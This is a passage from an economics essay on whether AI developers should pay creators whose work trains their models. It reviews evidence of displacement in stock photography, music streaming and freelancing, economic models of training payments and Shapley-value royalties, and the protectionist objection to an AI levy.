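Most of the drop also came before image generators could take anyone's customers. It is therefore better evidence for paying creators for developers' use of their work than for compensating them for lost sales. It is unclear whether money would have changed the photographers' minds. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* notes that the researchers did not ask them for their reasons. Contributors in the set were three times as likely as others to join Unsplash+, which pays photographers, as a levy would,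 but also forbids AI training on their pictures, which a levy would not.

Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the entire catalogue for commercial AI would have cut new uploads by 39 percent over three years, assuming that everyone reacted as the nature photographers did. New uploads would also have become more similar. This would be a problem for AI developers that need new material, even if photographers took as many pictures as before.

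### Music

In music, the number of AI tracks is a poor measure of how much people listen to them. The streaming service Deezer received about 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025. By April 2026 it was receiving 75,000 a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* (2026). These made up about 44 percent of new uploads, but AI tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer classed 85 percent of those streams as fraudulent, meaning they probably came from bots run to collect royalties. Genuine listening to AI music was therefore between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams.

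Listeners may not want much more AI music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell over six months, as some people who had liked the idea turned against it.

The streaming figures leave out the work that AI seems most likely to take. A company that wants 30 seconds of cheerful guitar for a training video may generate it and never put it on Deezer, and the composer who would have got the job loses the fee. Deezer's figures also cover only the AI tracks that its own detector catches.

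### The CISAC forecast

Campaigners for payment from AI companies can cite a December 2024 study from the International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers (CISAC). *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* forecasts that by 2028 AI will put at risk 24 percent of music creators' revenue and 21 percent of film and television creators' revenue. TVNews4U reported that the cumulative loss over five years would be €22 billion, including €10 billion in music.

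CISAC represents collecting societies, which would probably handle much of the money from any new payment scheme. It says it commissioned the forecast to show the "enormous value" that copyright works bring to AI companies, and it uses the results to urge policymakers to act quickly. CISAC's interest in the result is a reason to examine the consultants' method, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

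In CISAC's *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual*, the consultancy PMP Strategy first projected how much AI-generated music and video consumers and businesses would buy, and expected the market to grow from €3 billion to €64 billion by 2028. It then estimated how much of creators' existing revenue this output would replace. The result depends heavily on this second estimate. If AI music sells for €10 billion, for example, musicians lose €5 billion if half of it replaces human music, but €1 billion if a tenth does. The remaining sales are to people who would otherwise have bought no music or used something free. In 2024 there was little experience on which to base an estimate of the share replaced.

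Sixteen months after the forecast, people were uploading enormous quantities of AI music to Deezer, but hardly anyone there was choosing to listen to it. Streaming so far gives the 24 percent figure little support. The forecast could still come true, since it also covers music that businesses buy and has two years left to run. But it covers only income, and if musicians did lose a quarter of their revenue, the resulting drop in the number of songs they write might be large or close to zero.

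### Freelancers, volunteers and reporters

AI can raise income in one occupation and lower it in another. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, compared kinds of work on an online freelance platform before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Work and earnings fell for translators and rose for web developers. A likely explanation is that AI helps freelancers while clients still need someone to use it. Once a client can get an acceptable translation from the model alone, the speed AI adds to a translator's work is worth little.

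Occupations that benefit from AI can therefore start to lose work to it as models improve. Copywriters, designers and web developers who earned more with AI's help in 2023 may not do so in 2027.

Competition might also lead people to put less effort into each work. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which established creators who faced competition from AI produced lower-quality work. If this also happens outside experiments, the number of human works could stay level while their quality fell. Readers' ratings of human-written books have shown no such decline.

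Programmers help one another for free on question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, so they had no income to lose there, but they still contributed less after ChatGPT arrived. A 2024 study by Burtch and colleagues, as summarised by Peukert and colleagues, found fewer questions, fewer users, and fewer and poorer answers. Quinn and Gutt, in 2025, also found fewer contributions but thought their quality had improved. Both could be partly right if chatbots answered the easy questions and drew away some of the people who used to answer the hard ones. Money might not bring those people back, since many of them presumably wrote for an audience that now asks a chatbot instead.

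News sites also risk losing visits to AI summaries, but they pay their writers, partly from the advertising income those visits bring. A fall in traffic would matter more to the incentive argument in news than in most markets, because investigative reporting is so expensive. The number of reporters newspapers employ is a better measure of displacement than traffic, because a paper can make up for lost visits with subscriptions.

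People presumably stopped visiting these sites because a chatbot was quicker. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimate that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in American revenue for four leading AI companies. But their estimate covers everything people do with these tools, including writing emails and fixing spreadsheets, so weighing all $97 billion against the losses of illustrators and translators would greatly overstate what the public gets in exchange for their work.

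## What is owed to earlier work, in theory and in models of AI training

Even creators who have lost no sales to AI may have contributed to it, because developers built their models from existing work. Economists studied what later inventors owe earlier ones long before generative AI. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Scotchmer (1991) pointed out that most patent research looked at inventions one at a time, although almost all technical progress builds on earlier inventions.

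Suppose a laboratory spends $30 million developing a battery and earns $20 million from selling it. Another firm can then spend $10 million developing a cordless drill that requires the battery, and earn $40 million. The two products together cost $40 million and earn $60 million, so both are worth developing. But the laboratory loses money unless it receives at least $10 million of the drill maker's $30 million profit. Any payment between $10 million and $30 million gets both products made.

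If the battery costs only $15 million, the laboratory makes a profit without any payment from the drill maker. A royalty then just moves money from one firm to the other, and it may also prevent useful products. A royalty of 25 percent of sales would bring the laboratory $10 million from the drill. But a firm that could spend $10 million on an electric lamp and earn $13 million would keep only $9.75 million after the royalty, so it would drop the lamp. (Landes and Posner made the same objection to charging novelists for every plot they borrow.)

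Green and Scotchmer (1995), in *On the Division of Profit in Sequential Innovation*, considered how broader patents and agreements between inventors could give the first inventor a large share of the profit from later products. The timing of an agreement matters. Suppose the drill costs its maker $25 million to develop and brings in $40 million in sales, and the two firms bargain to an even split. If they bargain after the drill is finished, the $25 million is already spent, so they split the sales. The drill maker gets $20 million and loses $5 million, so a firm that expects this won't develop the drill. If they bargain beforehand, they split the expected profit of $15 million and both gain.

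Even an early agreement cannot usually give the first inventor all the profit, because the second firm also wants some. If the drill again costs $10 million to develop and the battery costs $40 million, a company that developed both would spend $50 million and earn $60 million. But a laboratory that develops only the battery and gets half of the other firm's $30 million profit from the drill would earn $35 million in total. That is less than the battery costs, so the laboratory doesn't develop it. Green and Scotchmer concluded that patents should last longer when different firms make the successive inventions than when one firm makes them all.

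A court could base the payment on what the first inventor lost or on what the second one gained, but either measure may fail on its own. Suppose the battery costs $30 million again, and the drill takes $5 million of the laboratory's $20 million in sales. If the court awards only that $5 million, the laboratory is still $10 million short of its costs. If it awards the drill maker's whole $30 million profit, that firm has no reason to make a drill. A payment halfway between the two, $17.5 million, leaves both firms with a profit. Chen and Sappington (2018), in *An optimal rule for patent damages under sequential innovation*, found that a mixture of the two measures, plus a fixed transfer between the inventors, can sometimes lead both to do the best amount of research.

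The case for paying the first inventor is weaker when many firms might find the next improvement. Suppose a software firm has an even chance of improving its program, then an even chance of improving the new version, and so on. If a patent keeps everyone else out, the firm earns $20 million a version and can expect two versions in all, or $40 million. If two rivals may copy the program and each tries a different approach, the chance that somebody improves it rises to seven in eight, and the expected number of versions rises to eight. The firm can copy its rivals' improvements too, so even if it earns only $6 million a version, it can expect $48 million.

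This example leaves out research costs and assumes that the firms cannot agree on licences. Bessen and Maskin (2009) reach a similar conclusion from a fuller model in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*. They argue that society, and even the inventors, may be better off without patents when each invention builds on the last and each firm follows a different line of research.

Most authors whose work went into today's AI models are in the position of the laboratory with the $15 million battery, because they wrote without expecting any money from AI.

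### Dividing the money among contributors

If developers do pay, someone has to decide how much each work contributed. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains from a joint effort. Imagine adding the owners' works to the training data one owner at a time and noting how much the model improves at each step. The amount an owner adds depends on who came before, so the rule takes the average over every possible order:

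φᵢ = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is owner i's share, n is the number of owners, S is the group of owners who come before owner i in a given order, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on that group's works. The sum covers all n! orders.

Suppose a model is worth 6 with A's work, 4 with B's work, 8 with both and nothing with neither. A's work adds 6 if it comes first. If it comes second, it raises the value from 4 to 8, adding 4. The average is 5. B's work adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for an average of 3. The two shares add up to 8, the full value of the model.

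The Shapley value is the only sharing rule that satisfies these four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, owners who always contribute equally get equal shares, an owner who never adds anything gets nothing, and an owner's share of two outputs together equals the sum of that owner's shares of each.

The results differ when works resemble each other. If the model is worth 6 with either work or with both, removing one doesn't change its value. A rule that paid each owner the value lost by removing their work would therefore pay both owners zero, even though the model would be worthless with neither work. The Shapley value gives each owner 3. With 100 such works, each owner would get 0.06.

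In a negotiation, though, each of the 100 works is as easy to replace as one detective novelist's books were in the earlier example. The owner of a single work in a large dataset can therefore charge almost nothing for it, even when the works together are worth a great deal. If collective bargaining or a law secured a payment for the whole collection, the owners could use the Shapley value to divide it.

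Wang and colleagues measure value by the model's probability of producing a particular output, such as a picture that a customer has paid for. They compare a model trained on some owners' works with one trained only on works in the public domain, and count each doubling of the probability as one unit of value. In the example above, A's paintings would make the picture 64 times as likely (six doublings), B's 16 times (four), and both together 256 times (eight). If the customer pays $1 and the developer keeps 60 cents, A gets 25 cents and B gets 15.

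To test the idea, Wang and colleagues trained an image model on a large art collection that excluded Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then trained it further on different combinations of the four painters' work. For each picture they tested, the largest share went to the painter whose style it resembled. The scheme would therefore pay for style, which copyright does not protect.

A similar test used text from five sources. When the output was a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts got the highest value. Text from the proceedings of the European Parliament, much of it not in English, got a negative value, which the payment formula would treat as zero.

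When a picture had no connection with any of the four painters, their shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues consider this reassuring because no painter gets an undue share. But it also means the four would split the royalty on a picture none of them had influenced.

Calculating the owners' shares exactly requires a separate model for every combination of owners, which means 16 models for four owners and more than a million for 20. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating the shares from a sample of combinations and a small fraction of sales. They expect the scheme to work best with a handful of large owners, since small owners' shares would be tiny and unreliable.

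They also assume that owners are honest. In the example of the two similar works, A could register the same work under two names. There would then appear to be three owners, each with a share of 2, so A would collect 4 and B only 2.

### Free training or permission to train

The Shapley value divides the money from works that already exist. To find out whether payment leads to better work in future, economists have to model how creators and AI companies respond to it.

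*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans 2024) models an author who decides how much effort to put into a work, and an AI company that later decides how good a model to train. Better works make training cheaper. But some of the AI model's users can get the author's work, or an imitation of it, without buying the original. Gans calls this leakage, and it lowers the price the author can charge.

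The best legal rule depends on whether the AI company and the author can bargain. Gans first considers small models, such as a chatbot that answers questions about one television series. The company knows whose work it needs and can negotiate before training. Whether or not the law requires permission, the two sides will agree to use the work if it saves the company more than leakage costs the author. The law affects only how much one side pays the other.

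The money still matters because the author expects it when deciding how good to make the work. In Gans's simplest version, the author chooses a quality of (1 − s)/4 without copyright and (2 − s + 2γ)/8 with it, where s is the chance that a user can get the work from the model and γ measures how much the work reduces the cost of training. If s is 0.2 and γ is 0.5, the quality is 0.20 without copyright and 0.35 with it. The best level for society would be about 0.63. Copyright is always better in this version, partly because requiring permission to train adds no deadweight loss. The author charges a price that half of readers will pay under either law.

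Gans rules out bargaining for large models because a developer that uses millions of works cannot tell in advance what each one contributes or whether it will leak. The developer therefore uses none of the works if permission is required and all of them if training is free. Free training is better if γ exceeds h²/(2(1 − h)), where h is the average chance of leakage. This threshold is 0.025 if h is 0.2 and 0.25 if h is 0.5.

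Gans prefers a third rule, under which the company may train on everything but must later compensate anyone whose loss exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of $1,000, a travel writer who lost $5,000 would get the full $5,000 back, and one who lost $200 would get nothing. Lowering the threshold improves the result as long as the company can afford to pay. With no threshold, authors would have as much reason to write well as if they could refuse to let the company train on their work, and the company could still use every work.

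This rule would require courts to measure each author's loss, and a levy would not. The rule also covers only leakage. Gans assumes that demand for everything else an AI model produces is independent of demand for the author's work. Novelists who lost readers to AI novels quite different from their own would have no claim, even if they each lost $5,000.

In *Generative AI and Copyright*, Yang and Zhang (2024) find that what is owed to earlier work depends on how much unused material developers still have. Creators in their model can work unaided, use an AI tool or make nothing. The tool saves them effort, but it helps the least skilled most, so the most skilled work unaided. Only good human work can improve the next version of the tool.

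With one set of values from their paper, the most skilled 26 percent of creators work unaided when training is free, and everyone else uses AI. If the quality of the tool doubles, only 7 percent still work unaided, and the developer has much less new human work to learn from. Paying creators can raise the share who work unaided. With the original tool, it rises from 26 to 40 percent if the developer buys every good human work for training at a sixth of what its creator earns from selling it to the public.

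Whether this extra human work is worth paying for depends on the supply of older material. Yang and Zhang cite AI video as a field where much of it remains unused. Paying for old footage makes the tool more expensive or worse without giving anyone a reason to shoot more. Free training therefore leads to the best model and the highest total surplus, which is the combined gains of creators, consumers and the AI company. Free training also raises creators' later income, because they are the tool's customers, but this result depends on the assumption that AI companies compete so hard that they pass on all their savings.

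In fields such as text, where developers have already used most of the older material, letting them train for free may leave them with too little new work. A moderate payment to creators is then generally best for both the model and total surplus. If the payment is too high, developers buy nothing, the model stops improving and creators earn nothing from training. The best payment is larger when AI works receive strong copyright protection, because more creators then switch to AI tools and it takes more money to keep enough of them working unaided.

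In this model, a good work earns the same amount no matter how many others are on sale. Creators start using AI because it suits them better, never because it has taken their customers. The model can therefore show when developers should pay for training material, but not how displacement affects human work.

### When the buyer sets the price

Gans assumes that authors and AI companies bargain on equal terms, but a novelist is unlikely to have as much bargaining power as a large AI company. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, assume that a single AI company names a price for each creator's work, and that creators then decide how much effort to make. In their model, requiring permission from every creator still leads to too little work, and the shortfall is worst for the most original creators.

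In a simple example, a reporter will work one hour a month for each dollar of hourly pay, so $50 an hour buys 50 hours. Each hour of original reporting adds $100 to the value of an AI company's model. The reporter's 100th hour takes effort worth $100, so 100 hours would be best for society. But to get 100 hours, the company would have to pay $100 an hour and would make no profit. It earns most by offering $50, which brings in 50 hours and a profit of $50 on each. The reporter therefore works half as many hours as would be best.

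Routine work falls less far short of the best amount than original work does. If hundreds of reporters cover the same press conference, the first few reports are valuable and the rest add little. The best amount of work from each reporter is therefore small, and if the company buys much less than that, it starts to lose the valuable reports. In a very large market of similar creators, Dai and colleagues find that each does about 79 percent of the best amount. They call the larger shortfall in original work an "originality penalty", though the company doesn't necessarily pay original creators a lower rate.

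The problem can get worse as models improve. Routine creators rely more on AI tools, so their work becomes more alike and less useful for training the next model. Suppose the company cannot tell original work from routine work and offers everyone the same price. If there are nine routine creators for every original one, and routine work has become almost worthless for training, the price cannot exceed about a tenth of what original work could be worth. Original creators with better options may leave. If they do, no amount of routine work can improve the model beyond a certain point. A company that could recognise original work, or that planned further ahead, might avoid this.

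As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators at once. Raising the reporter's pay to $100 an hour would leave the company with no reason to take part, so they combine an hourly rate with a fixed sum. Suppose the reporter gets $100 an hour minus a fixed $2,500. The reporter works 100 hours, because the last hour still pays $100, and receives $7,500. The reporter values the effort at $5,000, which leaves a gain of $2,500, twice the gain at $50 an hour. The company pays $7,500 for work that adds $10,000 to its model, so its profit is $2,500, the same as before.

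The intermediary would resemble a collecting society, but its main purpose would be to offset the company's power over prices. It would divide the creators' gains by a method related to the Shapley value. Dai and colleagues assume that the intermediary knows exactly how original each creator is and how much effort each one makes. No collecting society knows that, and Dai and colleagues present the scheme as a benchmark for designing a real one.

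A company that controls prices may also respond to a requirement to pay creators in ways that reduce their sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells both human and AI pictures, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. Two creators, one better than the other, sell pictures in different styles. Buyers' tastes lie between the two styles, and AI can match any taste exactly. The platform sets one price for human pictures and another for AI pictures. If a creator's income doesn't cover the costs of staying, they leave and withdraw their pictures from training, which makes the AI much less useful.

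When the platform pays nothing for training, it keeps all the revenue from AI pictures but only part of the revenue from human ones, so it has an incentive to move buyers to AI by raising the price of human pictures. But the weaker creator would leave if they lost too many sales, so the platform keeps the price of human pictures low enough for that creator to break even.

If the law requires the platform to share its AI revenue with the creators, the weaker creator no longer needs any customers, so the platform can raise the price of human pictures and still keep both creators' training data. The table shows the results for 1,000 buyers, using one set of values from the paper's figures. The values are scaled so that a perfectly matched picture is worth $7 from the better creator, $4 from the weaker one and $5.50 from AI. Creators receive 30 percent of the revenue from their own sales and,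 where the law requires payment for training, split 30 percent of the AI revenue equally.

| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human picture | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Buyers who choose the better creator | 349 | 75 |
| Buyers who choose the weaker creator | 49 | 0 |
| Buyers who choose AI | 602 | 925 |
| Better creator's income after costs | $277 | $814 |
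| Weaker creator's income after costs | $0 | $712 |
| Platform's profit | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Consumer surplus | $621 | $28 |
| Total surplus | $5,187 | $5,443 |

Both creators earn more although they sell far fewer pictures. Buyers lose almost all their surplus. Those who still want human pictures pay more for them, and those who switch to AI pay exactly what the AI picture is worth to them. Total surplus rises by about 5 percent because more buyers get a picture that matches their taste. The quality and price of AI pictures are the same in both columns, so the extra displacement comes entirely from the higher price of human pictures.

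Luo and colleagues find the same pattern when AI pictures take moderate effort to prompt. If prompting is difficult enough, the weaker creator gets some customers back. Whether the weaker creator stays can also depend on how the money is divided. With equal shares, the weaker creator stays even if their pictures add almost nothing to the AI's quality. If shares depend on each creator's contribution, a creator who adds very little may not earn enough to stay.

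### Where the disagreements come from

The four models differ less in their economic reasoning than in what they assume about creators and AI companies.

| | Who decides the payment | Creators' other income | Can AI take their customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gans, small models | Both sides, by bargaining | Sales to readers | Only through leakage |
| Gans, large models | The law | Sales to readers | Only through leakage |
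| Yang and Zhang | The law | Sales to the public | No |
| Dai and colleagues | One AI company | None | No |
| Luo and colleagues | The law | Sales on the platform | Yes |

The sharpest disagreement about free training comes from different assumptions about creators' other income. Dai and colleagues find that free training brings creative effort to zero, but the creators in their model have no customers except the AI company. In Yang and Zhang's model, creators also sell to the public, so many keep working when training is free. Most novelists today also sell to the public. If AI took nearly all their readers, their situation would be closer to the one Dai and colleagues describe, and payment for training would matter much more to what they wrote.

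Gans's case for free training of large models depends on bargaining being impossible. If a collecting society could license a million books in one contract, requiring permission would no longer keep those books out of training, and free training would lose its main advantage. But if the society asked for too much, Yang and Zhang's results suggest that the developer would stop buying, leaving creators with no income from training.

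When AI companies can train on creators' work without paying, who gains depends on how much the companies compete. In Yang and Zhang's model, competing companies pass the savings on to creators who use AI tools. In Luo and colleagues' model, a single platform keeps the savings, so requiring it to share its revenue makes both creators in the model better off. Real markets lie somewhere between these cases. Several companies sell general-purpose chatbots, but a photographer may depend on one or two large picture agencies.

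Luo and colleagues' finding on displacement applies to a narrower set of companies. The platform has to set the price of human work, as a picture agency can. A chatbot company cannot raise the price of novels to push readers towards its own stories. Creators must also be able to withdraw their work from later training. If the platform could keep using old pictures forever, it would have less reason to protect creators' sales even without paying them, so paying them would cause less additional displacement. The number of creators also matters. Losing one of only two would badly damage the AI, while a platform with a million could ignore any single departure, though it would still have to avoid a price that drove thousands away at once.

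None of the four models combines broad competition from AI with a choice about how much new work to make, which is the main gap for the incentive argument. In Yang and Zhang's model, creators decide whether to make new human work, but AI never takes their customers. In Luo and colleagues' model, AI can take customers, but each creator has a fixed collection of pictures and chooses only whether to stay or leave. They describe the effect on future work as an open question. The weaker creator in their model earns $712 with no customers. If the platform paid only for new pictures, that creator might keep working, but mainly to supply the AI.

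## The protectionist objection and the replies to it

In Luo and colleagues' model, requiring payment to creators leaves buyers worse off, and critics of a levy expect the same elsewhere. They argue that when buyers switch to a cheaper seller, the buyers usually gain more than the old seller loses, so that loss doesn't justify charging the new seller. In their view, such a charge would tax progress to protect incumbents.

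Economists use the term pecuniary externality for a loss that reaches people only through a change in prices or demand and that has matching gains elsewhere. If a new bakery takes customers from an old one, people in the town still have bread, and they pay less for it. Pollution is different, because when factory smoke dirties a neighbour's washing, nobody else gains the clean washing that the neighbour lost.

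Suppose a designer charges $200 for a logo and could earn $150 in the same hours doing other work. An AI service then offers an equally good logo for $20, which just covers its costs. The client saves $180, and the designer loses $50 by switching to the other work. Together they are $130 better off.

A levy of $190 on each AI logo would send the client back to the designer and waste the $130. With a levy of $30, the client would still use the AI service and the designer would receive $30. But the levy would raise the price to $50, so a market trader who would have paid $40 for a logo, and could never have afforded the designer, would go without.

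### Candles and sunlight

The best-known statement of the objection is an 1845 satire, *The Petition of the Manufacturers of Candles*, by the French free-trade campaigner Frédéric Bastiat. Its candlemakers complain that the sun is a foreign rival flooding the market with light at an astonishingly low price, and they ask the Chamber of Deputies to make everyone close their windows, shutters and skylights. They promise that the whole country will benefit, because more demand for tallow will mean more cattle, and more demand for oil will send out thousands of whaling ships, which will give France a navy.

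Bastiat was mocking deputies who voted to keep out cheap foreign goods. In his petition, a Lisbon orange sells for half the price of a Paris orange because the Portuguese sun supplies heat that a Paris grower has to buy, so half of the Lisbon orange is a gift. If the deputies exclude the orange because it is half free, they should be even more eager to exclude sunlight, which is entirely free.

The same reasoning applies to a $20 logo that used to cost $200. The creators whom AI hurts most are often those whose work it makes nearly free for everyone else. Advocates of levies also make claims like the one about the whaling ships. In *Creative Sovereignty as National Security*, Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine (2026) propose a British levy and count continued employment in the creative industries among its benefits. But the money a levy takes from AI users would have employed people elsewhere.

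*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, also makes a legal version of the objection. It criticises the U.S. Copyright Office for counting non-infringing new works as harm to the market for older ones.

The comparison with sunlight fails in one respect. The sun would go on shining if every candlemaker went out of business, but AI may need new work from the people it competes with.

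### The one-book market with an AI rival

The earlier example of a single book shows how much this matters. If the book were free, 10,000 people would read it, and each extra dollar on the price loses 1,000 of them, so P = 10 − Q. The book costs $20,000 to write. Now suppose that AI companies can supply, at no cost to themselves, works that readers value exactly as much as this book, and that competition keeps the price of those works at zero.

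If AI needs no new human work to do this, all 10,000 people read for free and nobody has to spend $20,000 on writing, so the gain is $50,000. Keeping AI out of the market so that the author could use an exclusive right would bring back the $5 price and reduce the net gain to $17,500. Protecting the author would therefore cost the public $32,500.

Free AI output is self-defeating if AI can produce such works only after a human has written the book. An author who expects AI to take every reader won't write it, so AI has nothing to learn from and readers get neither the human book nor the AI version.

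A levy could solve this problem. Let t be the levy in dollars on each AI copy. Since the copies are otherwise free, t is also the price, and 10 − t thousand people read. To pay for the book, the levy has to raise 20 thousand dollars:

t × (10 − t) = 20

t² − 10t + 20 = 0

t = 5 − √5 ≈ 2.76

The other solution, about $7.24, raises the same sum from far fewer readers. At $2.76 there are about 7,240 readers, and their consumer surplus is ½ × $7.24 × 7,240, or about $26,200. This is also the net gain, because the levy money exactly covers the cost of writing.

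| Net gain | AI needs no new human work | AI needs the new book |
|---|---|---|
| Free AI output | $50,000 | $0 |
| Levy of $2.76 a copy, paid for writing the book | $26,200 | $26,200 |
| Exclusive right, with AI kept out | $17,500 | $17,500 |

The levy works just as well when AI needs no human work, but in that case it is wasteful. The author spends $20,000 worth of time on a book that readers could have done without, and the higher price turns away 2,760 people. The public is $23,800 worse off than it would be with free AI output.

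A government would have to set one rule for many books without knowing which ones AI needs. If there were 100 books like this one, a levy on all of them would do better than free AI output only if AI needed at least 48. If it needed fewer, the protectionist objection would hold, even though some books would be lost.

These figures depend on strong simplifications. One is that readers don't care whether a person wrote the book, so the author keeps no loyal customers. In reality many readers do care, so a smaller levy would make up the author's income. The other simplifications are that AI costs nothing to run, that it either needs the book completely or not at all, that the government knows the book costs exactly $20,000, and that collecting the levy is free.

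The last assumption matters a good deal. If administration took 20 percent of the money, the levy would have to raise $25,000 to leave the author $20,000. This market can yield at most $25,000, and only at a price of $5. The net gain would then fall to $12,500, less than under the exclusive right.

Even the column that supports a levy does not show that AI users should be the ones to pay. The $20,000 public grant described earlier would deter no readers, so its net gain would be $30,000 minus any harm done by the taxes.

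### AI companies use their rivals' work

The most common reply to the candlemakers' comparison is that AI companies, unlike the sun, built their products from the work of the people they now compete with, mostly without paying. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include creators in their case for taxing AI partly because the companies gain value from creative works and the creators usually receive no share of it. A tax could redistribute some of that gain while courts and legislators continue to argue about fair use.

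This is a good reason to pay for inputs, but paying for them gives creators little protection from competition. The AI novel in the earlier example cost $6,000 to produce and sold for $1.60, against $7 for the human novel. Suppose the developer's payments for training material add $500 to the cost of producing each AI novel. With 10,000 sales, the price rises to $1.65, so the human novelist still loses nearly all the readers lost at $1.60.

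Using someone's work also does not always create a debt. Human writers learn from other people's books and owe no more than the price of a copy, which is why Judge Alsup compared AI training to teaching schoolchildren. A developer's use of a novel also leaves it intact, so the comparison with sunlight holds fairly well for books that already exist, and any claim to a share of the proceeds from using them rests on fairness.

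### Later models and readers need new human work

The case for protecting creators is stronger if AI companies will need new human work. Dai and colleagues use the phrase "curse of precision" for the decline that follows when reliance on good models makes human work more alike. Unlike model collapse, which results from training a model on its own output, this decline can happen even if the developer keeps buying new work from people.

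*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a payment scheme based on a revenue threshold. In the model, the scheme leads people to create more high-value work, reduces poor material in future training data, and raises the platform's profit.

That last result is a problem for anyone who wants a law, because if paying creators is profitable, a platform can do it voluntarily. A levy is useful only when the companies that benefit will not pay on their own. Suppose five AI developers would each gain $6,000 from a new book that costs $20,000 to write. Together they would gain $30,000, so the book is worth writing, but none of them would pay $20,000 alone, and each would rather let the others pay. A levy of $4,000 on each developer would get the book written and leave all five better off.

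A right to refuse training could achieve the same thing, because the author could sell each developer a licence for $4,000. The levy works better when there are too many small works to negotiate a licence for each one.

Readers and later writers also benefit from new work in ways that its author isn't paid for. A novelist may invent a way of telling a story that hundreds of others take up. If AI competition prevents that novel, the public loses what later writers would have learned from it, as well as the novelist's income. Buyers of AI novels don't gain what those writers lose. This loss would be just as large if the AI company had never copied a book.

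But it supports paying for unusual work, whether or not the author has lost sales. A levy fund that paid writers in proportion to their lost income would send most of its money to popular kinds of writing that AI imitates easily. It would pay little to a novelist with a new way of telling a story, because that novelist may never have had many readers to lose.

### Copyright has already raised prices

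The argument about pecuniary externalities works best when goods sell for about what they cost to supply, as candles roughly do. By design, copyright keeps the price of a book well above the cost of one more copy, so a lost sale can do more harm than the argument implies.

Suppose a reader values the $7 human novel at $10 and the $1.60 AI novel at $6. The reader buys the AI novel because it leaves them $4.40 better off, while the human novel would leave them $3 better off. Each copy costs $1 to deliver, so the human novel would have produced $9 of value and the AI novel produces only $5. The reader gains $1.40 from the switch and the AI publisher gains 60 cents after delivery costs, but the human novel's publisher loses $6, so total value falls by $4.

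A levy of $1.50 on the AI novel would send this reader back to the human novel, but it would also raise the AI novel's price to $3.10 for everyone else. A poorer reader who values the AI novel at $2.50 and could not afford the human one would buy neither. The levy gains $4 of value for each reader who returns to the human novel and loses $1.50 for each reader it prices out. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on how many readers there are of each kind, which nobody has measured.

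Competition can also correct the distortion. If the publisher cuts the price of the human novel from $7 to $5 to keep its readers, people who would have paid $6 can now buy it. This is a clear gain if the book still covers its costs, though a publisher that expects the lower price may not commission the next novel.

A payment to creators does not necessarily protect their sales. In Luo and colleagues' model, if the platform pays nothing for training, improvements in AI take no further customers from creators. If the law requires payment, the platform keeps raising the price of human pictures as AI improves, until AI serves the whole market. Meanwhile, both creators earn more from their training data. Buyers have reason to complain about that law, but it leaves human work less protected from competition.

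### People who lose work need help

In the logo example, the designer found other work worth $150. A 58-year-old designer who has drawn logos for 30 years may find none, and would then lose the whole $200 fee, less whatever the free hours are worth. The client's $180 saving would no longer cover that loss. Even when a new technology brings a net gain, the people it harms are seldom the ones who benefit.

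Economists have studied this problem most closely for robots. Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, show that a government should not tax robots or imports if it can give each loser a suitable lump sum, because it can then let the technology spread and share out the gains. Real governments can't do this, because they tax people by income and not by the kind of work they do. A small tax on robots can then be worthwhile because it slows the fall in the wages of workers whom robots replace, which Costinot and Werning call a "pecuniary motive" for a tax. Losses caused by price changes can therefore justify a charge, but only as a substitute for better ways of redistributing income.

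The recommended tax is low, at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value in the published paper, according to the MIT News report *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). The equivalent tax on imports is 0.03 to 0.11 percent. One study behind the robot estimate found that each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

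These rates are for industrial robots in the United States, and AI may affect wages differently. But if a similar rate applied to the price of the AI logo, the levy would be at most 74 cents on $20, which would not win back any client who used to pay $200. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises, because each further robot then has less effect on wages. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, they conclude that technological progress is "always welcome" even when a government's tax tools are limited.

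*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) examines how long a robot tax should last. In its 2020 revision, workers choose between routine and non-routine occupations before they start work and cannot change later. The best tax is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the decade from 2028, 0.6 percent in the decade from 2038 and zero after that. It falls to zero because the workers who chose routine jobs before robots became cheap have retired. Younger people can still choose their occupation, and generous treatment of routine workers would give them less reason to choose non-routine work.

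The government in this model has to promise to end the robot tax, but it will later want to extend it. In every decade there will be routine workers who can no longer retrain, and taxing robots a little longer would help them. Young people who expect an extension may take routine jobs after all. An AI levy would face the same pressure, and collecting societies and their members would argue for renewing it.

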